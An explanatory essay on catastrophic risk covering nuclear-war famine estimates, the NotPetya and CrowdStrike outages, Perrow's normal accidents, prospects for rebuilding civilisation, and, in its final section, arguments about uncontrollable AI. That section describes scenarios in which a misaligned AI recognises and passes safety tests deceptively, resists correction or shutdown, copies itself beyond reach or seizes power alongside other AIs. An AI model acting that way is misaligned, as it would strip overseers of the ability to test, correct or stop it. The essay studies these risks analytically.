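The amount of fuel in a city is especially hard to estimate. One method that the National Academies describe adds up the contents of buildings, and it gave 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre for American cities. Another multiplies the population by a fixed amount of fuel per person, such as 11 tonnes. For a crowded district with 20,000 people per square kilometre, this gives 220 kilograms per square metre. The fixed amount is probably too high for places where many people share small homes. Denser districts do contain more fuel, but a survey of homes in Kanpur, India,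 found an average of only 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. At that density of fuel, a district would reach 220 only if buildings more than seven storeys high covered all of its land, including the streets. A study of Washington, DC, found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes per person, depending on land use.

In 2018, however, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fire from one bomb in detail and concluded that a war with 100 such bombs would put little soot into the stratosphere and have only a small effect on the climate. Robock and others replied that Reisner's team had chosen a suburban area with too little fuel for a firestorm, the kind of fire that draws in its own winds and sends smoke highest. Recent wildfires support part of Robock's case, because smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere, spread around the world and stayed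 for months. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war that Xia's team studied, so they don't show that burning cities would produce enough soot to have a large effect on the climate.

The National Academies did not settle the matter, since their committee ran no models of its own. The committee found that uncertainty was relatively greatest about how cities burn and how people respond, at the two ends of the chain. It thought countries were more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them, and proposed that modellers study a large war with 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the 4,400-weapon case. Its remit did not include fallout. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the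 range of possible outcomes. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

The figure of 5.3 billion is therefore unreliable, though nobody can rule out a famine on that scale. Even taken at face value, it does not imply extinction, because about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people counted in the study would still have food. That is more than the world's population in 1800. Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries, partly because wheat would still grow in Australia, though the researchers expected many refugees to arrive.

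A nuclear war that left survivors would be an existential catastrophe only if they later died out or never rebuilt. Bostrom did not count a war between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. He did count an all-out nuclear war, partly because its effects on the climate were poorly known and partly because it was unclear whether people reduced to Stone Age conditions would be harder to wipe out than other animals.

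### Two digital failures

Computer networks also carry mistakes around the world in minutes. On 27 June 2017, a malicious program now called NotPetya infected the computers of people using M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for filing taxes. Attackers had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc and used its updates to get into customers' computers. NotPetya then copied itself from machine to machine, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, and scrambled the data on each one. It brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. The attackers demanded a ransom but had no way to restore the files.

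The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. The attack was meant to harm Ukraine, so the damage there was not a technological mistake. Its spread to the rest of the world probably was, since it disrupted companies in dozens of countries, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, which was a huge loss for the companies affected but only about what the world economy produced in an hour.

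The shipping company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's containers, almost lost the records that showed who could use its network. About 150 servers around the world each held a copy. They updated one another constantly, so any of them could replace any other, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. NotPetya wiped every one that was switched on. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack. That server had failed independently of the others, the condition that Eubanks identified for hard drives. Staff carried the data to England, and Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while moving much of its cargo by hand. It estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

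The other failure involved no attacker. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and watches for intruders. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a small update that required the program to read 21 pieces of information, but the program received only 20. When it tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed on about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

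CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many of the affected computers crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to go to each one and delete the file. About 97% of the machines running the program were working again within six days. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

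In the CrowdStrike failure, the steps of the correction loop took very different lengths of time. Noticing and stopping the mistake took just over an hour, but repairing most of the damage took about a week, because the update had left the machines unable to receive a fix on their own. The company now releases such updates to a few machines first and lets customers choose when to install them. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

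### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why small faults sometimes become disasters. In what he called a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to fix problems, whereas an assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, so everyone can see where it has stopped. Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident that no one foresaw and no one can interrupt in time. By "normal" he meant that such accidents come from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent.

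At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators believed the valve had closed. Other instruments misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, and they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Each fault was small, and engineers had prepared for most of them separately, but nobody had prepared for this combination.

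Perrow thought that more safety equipment could make a system less safe, because each device adds another part that can interact with the rest. He also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. People on the spot need freedom to investigate a strange fault, but when a system moves fast, everyone must follow orders from the centre. He found no good solution for some technologies, and he recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

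Other researchers disagreed. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, spare staff and a rule that even junior crew could halt an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the records of American nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's explained them better. One of his cases was a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs that crashed in 1968 near the American base at Thule, in Greenland. The bomber was there to monitor the base's warning radar, so that commanders would know whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. If the crash had destroyed the radar or set off one of the bombs, this precaution would have produced the signs of an attack.

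Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, which weakens his theory because it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. He also said that most accidents have simpler causes, and the CrowdStrike failure probably had one. It clearly spread through tight coupling, since millions of machines accepted the same update within 78 minutes, but the fault itself was a mismatch between 20 and 21 input values that ordinary testing could have found.

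### What computers make easy to undo

The great advantage of digital systems over boilers and reactors is that people can copy them exactly and cheaply. An engineer who installs new software can keep the old version and switch back to it if the new one fails, which is called rollback. A company can also back up its data, and when it finds a flaw it can send the same correction (a patch) to every customer overnight.

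Rollback also lets a company use more trial and error. Some firms release new software many times a day. They send each version to a small share of users, watch for errors, and automatically restore the previous version if errors rise. Each trial may do slight harm for a few minutes. Wildavsky's case for learning by experience is strongest here, because the mistakes are small and the evidence arrives almost at once.

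These methods work only if people make copies before a failure, keep them where the failure cannot reach them, and install patches. Maersk had a copy out of reach only by luck. Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw three months before NotPetya exploited it, but many organisations had not installed it on every computer. One unpatched computer could be enough to let NotPetya in, and it could then use stolen passwords to spread to patched machines.

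Copying can also make a mistake permanent, because a backup can restore lost data but not lost secrecy. The US National Security Agency had discovered the flaw in Windows and built a tool to exploit it. After somebody published the tool in April 2017, criminals or governments could use it, and the agency could not get it back. The same is true of private information. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background records on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The office could improve its security and people could change their passwords, but they could not change their fingerprints.

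Restoring a computer system does not undo the harm its failure caused outside it. A hospital may recover its records within a week, but it cannot bring back a patient who died because an operation was delayed. A power grid failure lasting months would be more dangerous than NotPetya was, because cities depend on electricity for their water and much of their food, and damaged transformers can take a year or more to replace. No country has had a nationwide outage of that kind.

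### One era, two changes

The label "nuclear-digital-global era" joins two changes that have little in common except their date and reach. Nuclear weapons made possible a few mistakes that would affect the whole world and could conceivably end humanity, and people might have only minutes to prevent them. Mistakes on computer networks are far more numerous and spread just as fast, but people usually repair them within days or weeks, often with lasting improvements. Worldwide trade doesn't quite fit either description. It can pass a shortage from one country to the next, but it also lets countries with food or spare parts help those without. Xia's team found that famine would be much worse if trade stopped.

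The good record of software repair is no reason for comfort about nuclear weapons, because an engineer who withdraws a bad update has learned from an actual failure, while the officers of 1979 and 1983 had to prevent one. The nuclear near misses also don't show that every computer failure threatens civilisation. Most of the world's computers still worked after both NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update, so there were plenty of unaffected outsiders.

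Nuclear and digital mistakes can still combine, because the nuclear powers rely on computers to detect attacks. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from ordinary digital faults that a technician could fix in an afternoon by deleting a file or replacing a chip. If a president had launched missiles in response to either alarm, fixing the fault would not have stopped them.

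## Could an industrial civilisation that collapsed today be rebuilt?

Even in the largest nuclear war that Xia's team modelled, more than a billion people would still have food, but their descendants might not be able to rebuild an industrial society. In *Of Men and Galaxies*, the astronomer Fred Hoyle (1964) argued that people had exhausted, or soon would, the coal, oil and rich metal ores that had made advanced technology possible, and that no species could regain that technology without them, however competent it was. He called industrial development "a one-shot affair" and thought that intelligent life on any other planet would also get only one chance.

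If Hoyle was right, a worldwide collapse would be terminal in Bostrom's sense even if millions of people survived. But his argument holds only if the easily reached deposits are gone and there is no other way to industrialise, and both claims are doubtful.

### Coal, wood and water

Plenty of coal remains near the surface. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse for the Forethought Foundation, points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018. That is about twice what Britain mined in 1850, a century into its industrial revolution. It is a surface mine, so survivors could reach the coal without deep shafts or pumps. They would dig much more slowly than today's miners, who use explosives and huge excavators, but they would need much less coal at first.

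This advantage shrinks as people burn the coal that is easiest to reach. The philosopher William MacAskill, who discusses collapse in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with current natural resources, but below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, an essay on how each civilisation depletes resources for the next, quotes these figures from his notes. They are personal judgements, not calculations. MacAskill argues for cutting carbon emissions partly because it leaves fuel for survivors. In *William MacAskill*, a review of the book, Clover (2022) expects many readers to find this argument absurd or too abstract. But leaving coal in the ground also limits global warming, so preserving it for survivors requires no separate effort.

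In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell (2015) considered what survivors could do without easily accessible fossil fuels. The Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." He worries that people might never get the chance to improve inefficient machines. Early steam engines turned less than 1% of the heat in their fuel into useful work, and were worth running mainly because many stood at coal mines, where fuel was very cheap. He also worries that making metal, glass, concrete and fertiliser takes a great deal of heat. He suggests burning wood for heat and using renewable energy for electricity.

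Wood can replace coal even in ironmaking, since ironworks in Brazil still use charcoal from eucalyptus plantations, but growing enough of it takes a lot of land. If 3 tonnes of dry wood give as much heat as 2 tonnes of coal, Britain would have needed 75 million tonnes of wood a year to replace the roughly 50 million tonnes of coal it mined in 1850. At a yield of 5 tonnes per hectare a year, that would have taken 15 million hectares of woodland, or about two thirds of Great Britain. Britain could therefore have had only a much smaller industrial revolution on wood alone. A thinly populated country with large forests would have more woodland per person, and after a severe collapse most countries would be thinly populated.

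Water and wind could do much of the mechanical work. Britain's first cotton mills ran on water wheels, and survivors who knew how a generator works could use a water wheel to make electricity without first going through a century of steam. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. That could run a workshop, but the average American uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours a year, counting every kind of energy, so one such windmill could not support even one person at that standard.

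### Metal, seeds and books

Hoyle's point about ores is weaker than his point about fuel, because using metal doesn't destroy it. Copper mines now work ore that averages only about 0.6% copper, while an old electric cable is nearly pure copper. Survivors would gain even more from scrap aluminium. Extracting aluminium from ore takes so much electricity that nobody could do it cheaply until the 1880s, but scrap melts at 660 °C, which a charcoal fire can reach. Rodriguez describes a machinist who built a metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal.

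Scrap metal would not last indefinitely. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* estimates that much of today's refined metal would corrode and scatter within perhaps 500 years, and that recycling also loses some each time. If each round loses 5%, about half is gone after 13 rounds, which would take 130 years if people recycled their metal every ten years, as the essay assumes. That is probably too pessimistic for steel, since bridges and buildings can last much longer. Rusted girders would also be worth smelting, because rust is iron oxide, which is what many iron ores consist of. The ruins would still help most if people began rebuilding within a few centuries.

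Survivors would also inherit crops that earlier farmers had spent thousands of years breeding. Rodriguez suggests that people who had lost farming altogether could find seeds in vaults, but this would work only for a limited time, because most seeds die within years or decades unless they are kept cold and dry. Survivors would need older varieties, since many modern farms sow hybrids whose offspring do not reliably resemble their parents. But hundreds of millions of people already farm with little machinery, so it is hard to think of a disaster that would end farming everywhere and still leave many survivors.

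Books are more likely to survive. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper could last for centuries. That figure is too high, because it includes libraries in the wetter parts of those countries. But even if only one in a hundred survived, there would be 800 libraries, far apart and unlikely to all be destroyed at once. After the Second World War, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the record of civilisation and burying perhaps ten copies around the country. They dropped the plan, partly because they thought libraries in university towns would survive anyway.

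People can have a book without being able to use it. Rodriguez mentions that people mostly stopped building in concrete after the Romans and did not recover the art until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. She thinks books would prevent such a loss today, but a Roman treatise by the architect Vitruvius that described how to make concrete survived throughout the Middle Ages. The modern advantage is that printing has made enormous numbers of copies. Printing does less to preserve skills that people learn mainly by practice, such as surgery or precision machining, and a small population would be most likely to lose these skills, for the reasons Henrich gave.

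### How long might rebuilding take?

Rodriguez considers a very pessimistic case where survivors have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return quickly if the climate allows it, because people invented it separately in several regions within about 5,000 years after the climate stabilised at the end of the last ice age.

Industry is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song China came close, and that only bad luck stopped them. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that encouraged invention. The British revolution spread around the world before anyone else had time to start their own, so the lack of a second one doesn't show which view is right.

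Rodriguez therefore assumes that a farming society has the same small chance of industrialising every year, with an average wait of 10,000 years. This gives a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. In her pessimistic version, where Britain was very lucky, the average wait is 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster the survivors would be than people were the first time:

| What survivors would have | Effect on speed |
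|---|---|
| Leftover materials, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and old machines to copy | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

The low figures multiply to about 3 and the high ones to 90. Dividing the two average waits by these numbers produces her estimates of 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic version.

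Her last step is to ask whether humanity would survive that long. If recovery and natural extinction each have a constant chance per year, the chance that recovery comes first is

1 / (1 + average years to recover × yearly chance of extinction)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the upper limit on the natural extinction rate at one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 97% chance of surviving through a 30,000-year recovery and a 99.99% chance of surviving through a 100-year one. If the limit is based only on the record of our own species, it rises to one in 14,000 a year, and the chance of surviving through a 30,000-year recovery falls to 32%.

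The range of 97% to 99.99% is the chance that natural disasters leave people enough time to rebuild, assuming they would eventually do so. It is not the chance that rebuilding is possible. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and later published it with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme global warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

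Florian Jehn, in Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), looked instead at how long each step took historically.

| Transition | Typical time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years, or perhaps 500 after a partial setback | Prehistoric population downturns, and the time farming took to become established in the Near East |
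| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | How quickly societies became more complex in 23 historical sequences |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

Together these come to about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The first row is the least certain because it relies on the downturns that Riris and colleagues measured, and a population can regain its numbers without inventing farming. Jehn also stresses that these times are for societies that did make each transition, in favourable conditions. People lived for nearly 200,000 years without making the first transition, and he is unsure whether survivors would ever make the last. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years, but like other late industrialisers it could learn from industrial countries,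 which survivors of a worldwide collapse could not do.

Jehn's total is longer than Rodriguez's main estimate because he mostly assumes the original pace of development, while she expects farming to return within years and accounts for everything survivors would inherit. Her approach seems better for the first few centuries, when survivors could still learn from books and machines. If rebuilding hadn't begun by then, Jehn's figures would be a better guide.

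The small literature on recovery is also less independent than it looks. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research and MacAskill advised her on it, so their broad agreement that recovery is possible is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

### Repeated collapse and recovery

A rebuilt civilisation could collapse again. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* introduces two calculators for estimating what might follow, based on a model that divides the future into stages. After a catastrophe, survivors may struggle to stay alive, then live in a pre-industrial society, then in an industrial one. The next stage is dangerous because people have weapons or other technology that could destroy their civilisation. In later stages, people settle several planets and finally other star systems, so a single disaster could hardly kill everyone. From each stage,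 civilisation may advance, fall back to an earlier stage or go extinct. A later version omits the struggle to stay alive because Rodriguez had concluded elsewhere that people would almost certainly get through it.

The main idea needs only three numbers. In each round, suppose that a civilisation like ours reaches lasting safety with chance s, collapses with chance c, or otherwise goes extinct. After a collapse, people rebuild with chance r and start another round, and if they don't rebuild, they never reach safety. Let P be the chance of reaching safety eventually. Since people in the next round face the same chances as before,

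P = s + c × r × P

which gives

P = s / (1 − cr)

For illustration, let s be 0.75 and c be 0.2, which leaves a 5% chance of extinction in each round. None of these numbers is an estimate.

| Chance of rebuilding (r) | Eventual safety, seen from today | Eventual safety, just after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 0 | 75% | 0% |

In this example, rebuilding seems to make only a modest difference to today's chance of eventual safety, because a collapse probably never happens. After a collapse, however, rebuilding is the only way to reach safety. A collapse therefore lowers the chance of eventual safety from P to rP, destroying a share 1 − r of humanity's prospects, while extinction destroys all of them. On MacAskill's figures, the loss from a collapse would be at most 5% of the loss from extinction with today's resources, but more than 10% if people had already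 burned the easily accessible fuel.

This calculation assumes every round is alike. If the second civilisation had poorer ores, less fuel and a worse climate, it would probably take longer to get through the dangerous stage. Suppose people have a 90% chance of rebuilding, but the second civilisation has only a 50% chance of reaching safety and nobody rebuilds after it. The chance of eventual safety is then 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 84%. The first collapse would lower it to 45%, a reduction of nearly half, compared with 10% under the simple formula.

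*Fruit picking as an existential risk* bases this argument on an annual risk of collapse. If that risk is 0.1% and our civilisation needs another 40 years to reach safety, it has a 96% chance of getting there. The essay counts the whole dangerous stage as 120 years, starting in 1945. If a second civilisation took four times as long, or 480 years, its chance would be 62%, and if it took sixteen times as long, only 15%. The essay is right that someone can be optimistic about recovering lost technology but not about reaching safety. But it has no real evidence for a factor of four or sixteen, and it gets the 40 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate for a colony on Mars. A poorer civilisation might also take longer to build dangerous weapons, or be more careful because it knew what had happened to the last one.

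A damaged climate could make a collapsed civilisation less likely to rebuild and less likely to be safe afterwards. MacAskill, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), finds it hard to see how warming could lead directly to collapse, because richer countries could adapt and farming would suffer less in temperate regions than in the tropics. That is plausible while there are rich countries, but survivors of a collapse caused by something else would have to farm in the same heat without air conditioning, modern irrigation or imported food, which is closer to the case that worries Rodriguez.

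### Is regaining technology enough?

Rodriguez's estimate gives by far the largest effect to surviving institutions and values, such as property rights, honest government and respect for scientific method, and she calls this part very speculative. Without this factor, survivors would rebuild at between about half and nine times the original speed, and her main estimate would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

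She expects institutions to last because many have done so for centuries, and modern Western governments still resemble Roman ones in some ways. But those institutions survived among people who had a use for them. A small group of hunters would have little use for a patent office, just as the Greeks had little use for scribes after the palaces fell. They could read about courts and elections in a surviving book, but to make them work, they would also have to trust each other enough to accept a verdict or an election defeat.

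Rodriguez is probably right that survivors would not give up technology for good, even if they blamed it for the disaster. Such a rejection would have to hold everywhere for centuries, and von Neumann's objection to bans also applies to it.

Survivors could also regain the technology without the values and institutions that made it tolerable. MacAskill argues in his book that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, so a second industrial society might keep slaves. It might also learn how to build nuclear weapons from old physics books before it had treaties or habits of restraint to control them. Recoverability includes restoring what a group values, so a society that rebuilt its power stations and grew rich under a tyranny would not have recovered in that sense. A later society might also improve on today's institutions, which are not the best possible.

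Hoyle was therefore too pessimistic, at least while there is still coal near the surface. If farming survived anywhere, people would probably rebuild an industrial society within a few thousand years, though no one has good evidence for a precise probability. Humanity could recover from a collapse, but not from extinction. The difference is much smaller for particular peoples, because a nation whose members had died or scattered, and whose language nobody spoke any more, would not return when others rebuilt industry. Those who lived through the collapse would probably not see the recovery either.

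## Why might a mistake with advanced AI allow no second attempt?

Survivors of a collapse could take as long as they needed to rebuild, even centuries, because nothing would be working to stop them. A misaligned AI might try to stop people from recovering. If it were capable enough to succeed, people could never correct the mistake of building it, even if most of them were still alive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, is the best-known advocate of this argument. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment is the opposite of misalignment, and a critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Yudkowsky set the argument out again in 2026 and suggested calling it the "Irretrievability Problem", because he thought people kept misunderstanding the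 older phrase. It has three steps:

1. A misaligned AI that was capable enough could prevent people from correcting it. For example, it might kill them, or copy itself to computers they could not reach.
2. People can count on surviving a failed experiment only if the AI involved is unable to do this.
3. Whatever keeps the first sufficiently capable AI safe must therefore work in conditions where nobody could test it beforehand.

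Having only one attempt doesn't make failure certain. Yudkowsky's worry is that people can't go back and try again after an AI destroys everything. He thinks that if they could go back four years each time, they would work out within a century which ideas really worked.

All engineers face some difference between tests and real use, but an AI might also know whether it is being tested. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a thief who can think ahead will repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

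Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new AI would seize power if it could, and that 99% of safe AIs pass a certain test. If only 10% of dangerous AIs pass, a pass lowers that chance from 10% to about 1%. But if dangerous AIs usually recognise the test, so 95% of them pass, a pass lowers it only to 9.6%. Repeating the test would help little, because an AI that recognised it once would probably do so again.

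Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people can gather "all sorts of information" from earlier experiments with weaker systems, but he claims they may not learn enough.

### Viking 1

One of his examples is the loss of a spacecraft that engineers had designed to be correctable. NASA's Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976 and could receive new instructions by radio. According to Mudgway's *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (1983), one of its two receivers had failed by the lander's last years. The other worked only through the main antenna, which a stored program kept pointed at Earth. The program was valid until 1994, and NASA hoped to keep receiving pictures and weather reports until then.

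By January 1982, three of the Viking 1 lander's four batteries were holding much less charge. Engineers tried to restore them by draining them deeply, but in one case 80% of the regained capacity was gone within four months. In August, battery experts recommended a new routine for charging and draining, and engineers added it to the instructions they sent to Mars. After one of these transmissions, the lander went silent. NASA dates the loss to 11 November 1982 and blames "a faulty command sent from Earth". According to Yudkowsky, the new battery software had overwritten the program that pointed the antenna.

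(He also writes that the antenna no longer pointed at the orbiter that had carried the lander to Mars. In fact engineers had switched off the orbiter's transmitters in August 1980, and the lander was communicating directly with Earth.)

For four months, engineers sent commands to Viking Lander 1 to turn on its transmitter, recharge its batteries and move its antenna. They gave up in March 1983. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) mentions a last hope that the lander might start transmitting on its own on 5 May, as it was programmed to do. NASA never regained contact.

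Engineers could correct mistakes on Viking 1 only by radio, so they could not correct one that broke the radio link. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, technicians could at least go to each computer in person, which was impossible with Viking 1.

The error may have been avoidable, since engineers could have tried the new commands on a replica on Earth. The lander had also received instructions successfully for six years, so the case shows only that a means of correction can fail. A misaligned AI would add a danger that Viking did not have, because it might deliberately stop its developers from correcting it. Developers expect to correct an AI by retraining it or shutting it down, and either would make the AI less likely to achieve almost any goal it had.

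### Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky uses another spacecraft to show that careful people with good theories can still miss something. NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought propellant had probably leaked past valves during the eleven-month flight, then reacted in the pipes when the spacecraft prepared its engine. NASA understood the relevant physics and chemistry very well and could test parts in a vacuum on Earth, but those tests did not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in space.

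NASA got another attempt with a new spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, which carried copies of several of the lost instruments and reached Mars in 1997. The scientists who had spent years on Mars Observer could not get it back, but space exploration could recover because the loss harmed no one on Earth.

His third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its eastern border in 1929. French commanders thought an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest further north, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 German forces crossed the forest and were over the river Meuse on the fourth day. France surrendered within six weeks and had no chance to build a better line.

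Several readers objected that this repeats a popular misunderstanding. The Maginot Line was supposed to push any attack north into Belgium, where the best French and British armies would meet it, and the Germans did mostly go around the line. The fatal mistake was to leave the Ardennes weakly defended, although French war games had suggested the danger. The correction doesn't change Yudkowsky's point, because the French learned of their mistake too late to fix it.

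The comparison with AI is weaker for two other reasons. Germany also had only one attempt at this attack, and it succeeded, so having a single attempt doesn't make failure likely. And France recovered in 1944 because Britain, the United States and other allies were still fighting. If a misaligned AI took control of the whole world, there would be no outsiders to help.

### Speed

Von Neumann thought that human reactions limited the pace of most technology, but an AI might escape that limit. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the usual reasoning, which is that the switches in a computer chip operate far faster than neurons, so an AI could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. This is an inference from how computers work, since nobody has seen an AI try to take over the world.

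An AI thinking at 1,000 times human speed could do 8,000 hours of thinking, or about four years of full-time work, if left alone for an eight-hour night. Its speed would shorten the correction window in the inequality for recovery, and if it also hid what it was doing, people would take longer to notice.

However fast an AI thinks, cells take time to grow and factories take time to build, so a plan that depended on either would give people longer to respond. An attack on computer networks would not give them that time, since even NotPetya, which had no intelligence, spread in seconds.

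### Learning when some errors are permanent

Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of the problem. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Yet most theories of how machines learn assume that a learner can make up for any error later, so it can safely try every possible action.

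A choice called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty of learning from a mistake that cannot be undone. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, a learner that picks at random will receive, on average, T/2 less reward over T steps than one that knows the answer. Its average loss per step stays at one half however long it continues, because it cannot switch after finding out which action was right.

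Some earlier theories avoid this difficulty by using a standard that covers only what a learner does after its mistakes. By that standard, a learner stuck in Hell performs perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

Plaut and colleagues instead give the learner a mentor. At each step, the learner sees its situation and can ask the mentor to show what they would do. Asking every time would be safe but pointless, so the learner also needs to judge how closely a new situation resembles earlier ones. The researchers assume that it can measure this resemblance, and that a lesson from one situation applies to similar ones, but less reliably the more they differ.

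They measure success by regret, which is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when both start from the same place. They prove that, under these and some standard assumptions, there is a method for which

regret / T → 0 and number of questions / T → 0

as T increases. The learner comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. This holds even if there are infinitely many possible situations and nobody can ever reset the learner to its starting point. An early disaster that the mentor would have avoided could cost an amount proportional to T, so the first ratio can reach zero only if the chance of such a disaster does too.

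The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The proven limit on regret grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To halve the limit on average regret, the learner therefore needs 2^(2n + 2) times as many steps. That is 16 times as many if n is 1, but about 4 million times as many if n is 10. (A learner may do better than the limit.)

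This result counts against the idea that nobody can learn safely where some errors are permanent. But it relies on a mentor who already knows how to avoid disaster, and the learner's guarantee is only as good as the mentor's choices. People may not know the safe action in a situation that only a superintelligence understands. The learner also asks for help because its designers programmed it to. A misaligned AI might recognise that a situation was new and that it could now win, and decide not to ask.

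### What would make a try critical?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to make Yudkowsky's phrase more precise in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that even a sip of bottled water is a critical try, since the bottle might contain poison, but people drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. An error that would be final is therefore alarming only when it is also reasonably likely.

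People also sometimes succeed at a complex task the first time. Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example, and says that people usually manage this by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. Before the first landing in 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back, so almost everything except the landing itself had already worked. But an AI, unlike the Moon, might behave differently in a rehearsal than it would when more is at stake.

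For AI, Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four versions of this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Can people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over alone | Perhaps, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI |
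| Coordinated | Several AIs could take over by working together | Harder, since people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlated | Many AIs seeking power at about the same time could disempower humanity without cooperating | Harder still, since stopping AIs from communicating would not be enough |
| Long-term correlated | The same, but over a longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, since people have more time to notice and correct each case |

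In the short-term case, a war or natural disaster might weaken governments and give many AIs a reason to seek power at the same time. The long-term case resembles a gradual loss of control.

Carlsmith's scheme shows that people can reduce the danger by limiting what AIs are able to do, as well as by improving their goals. There may also be no clear moment when an AI becomes able to take control, only a series of AIs with a growing chance of succeeding if they tried. People might not know that they were deploying one that could, and surviving the first such AI would not protect them from the next. Because these risks would accumulate, people would survive in the long run only if the danger from each new AI fell quickly enough.

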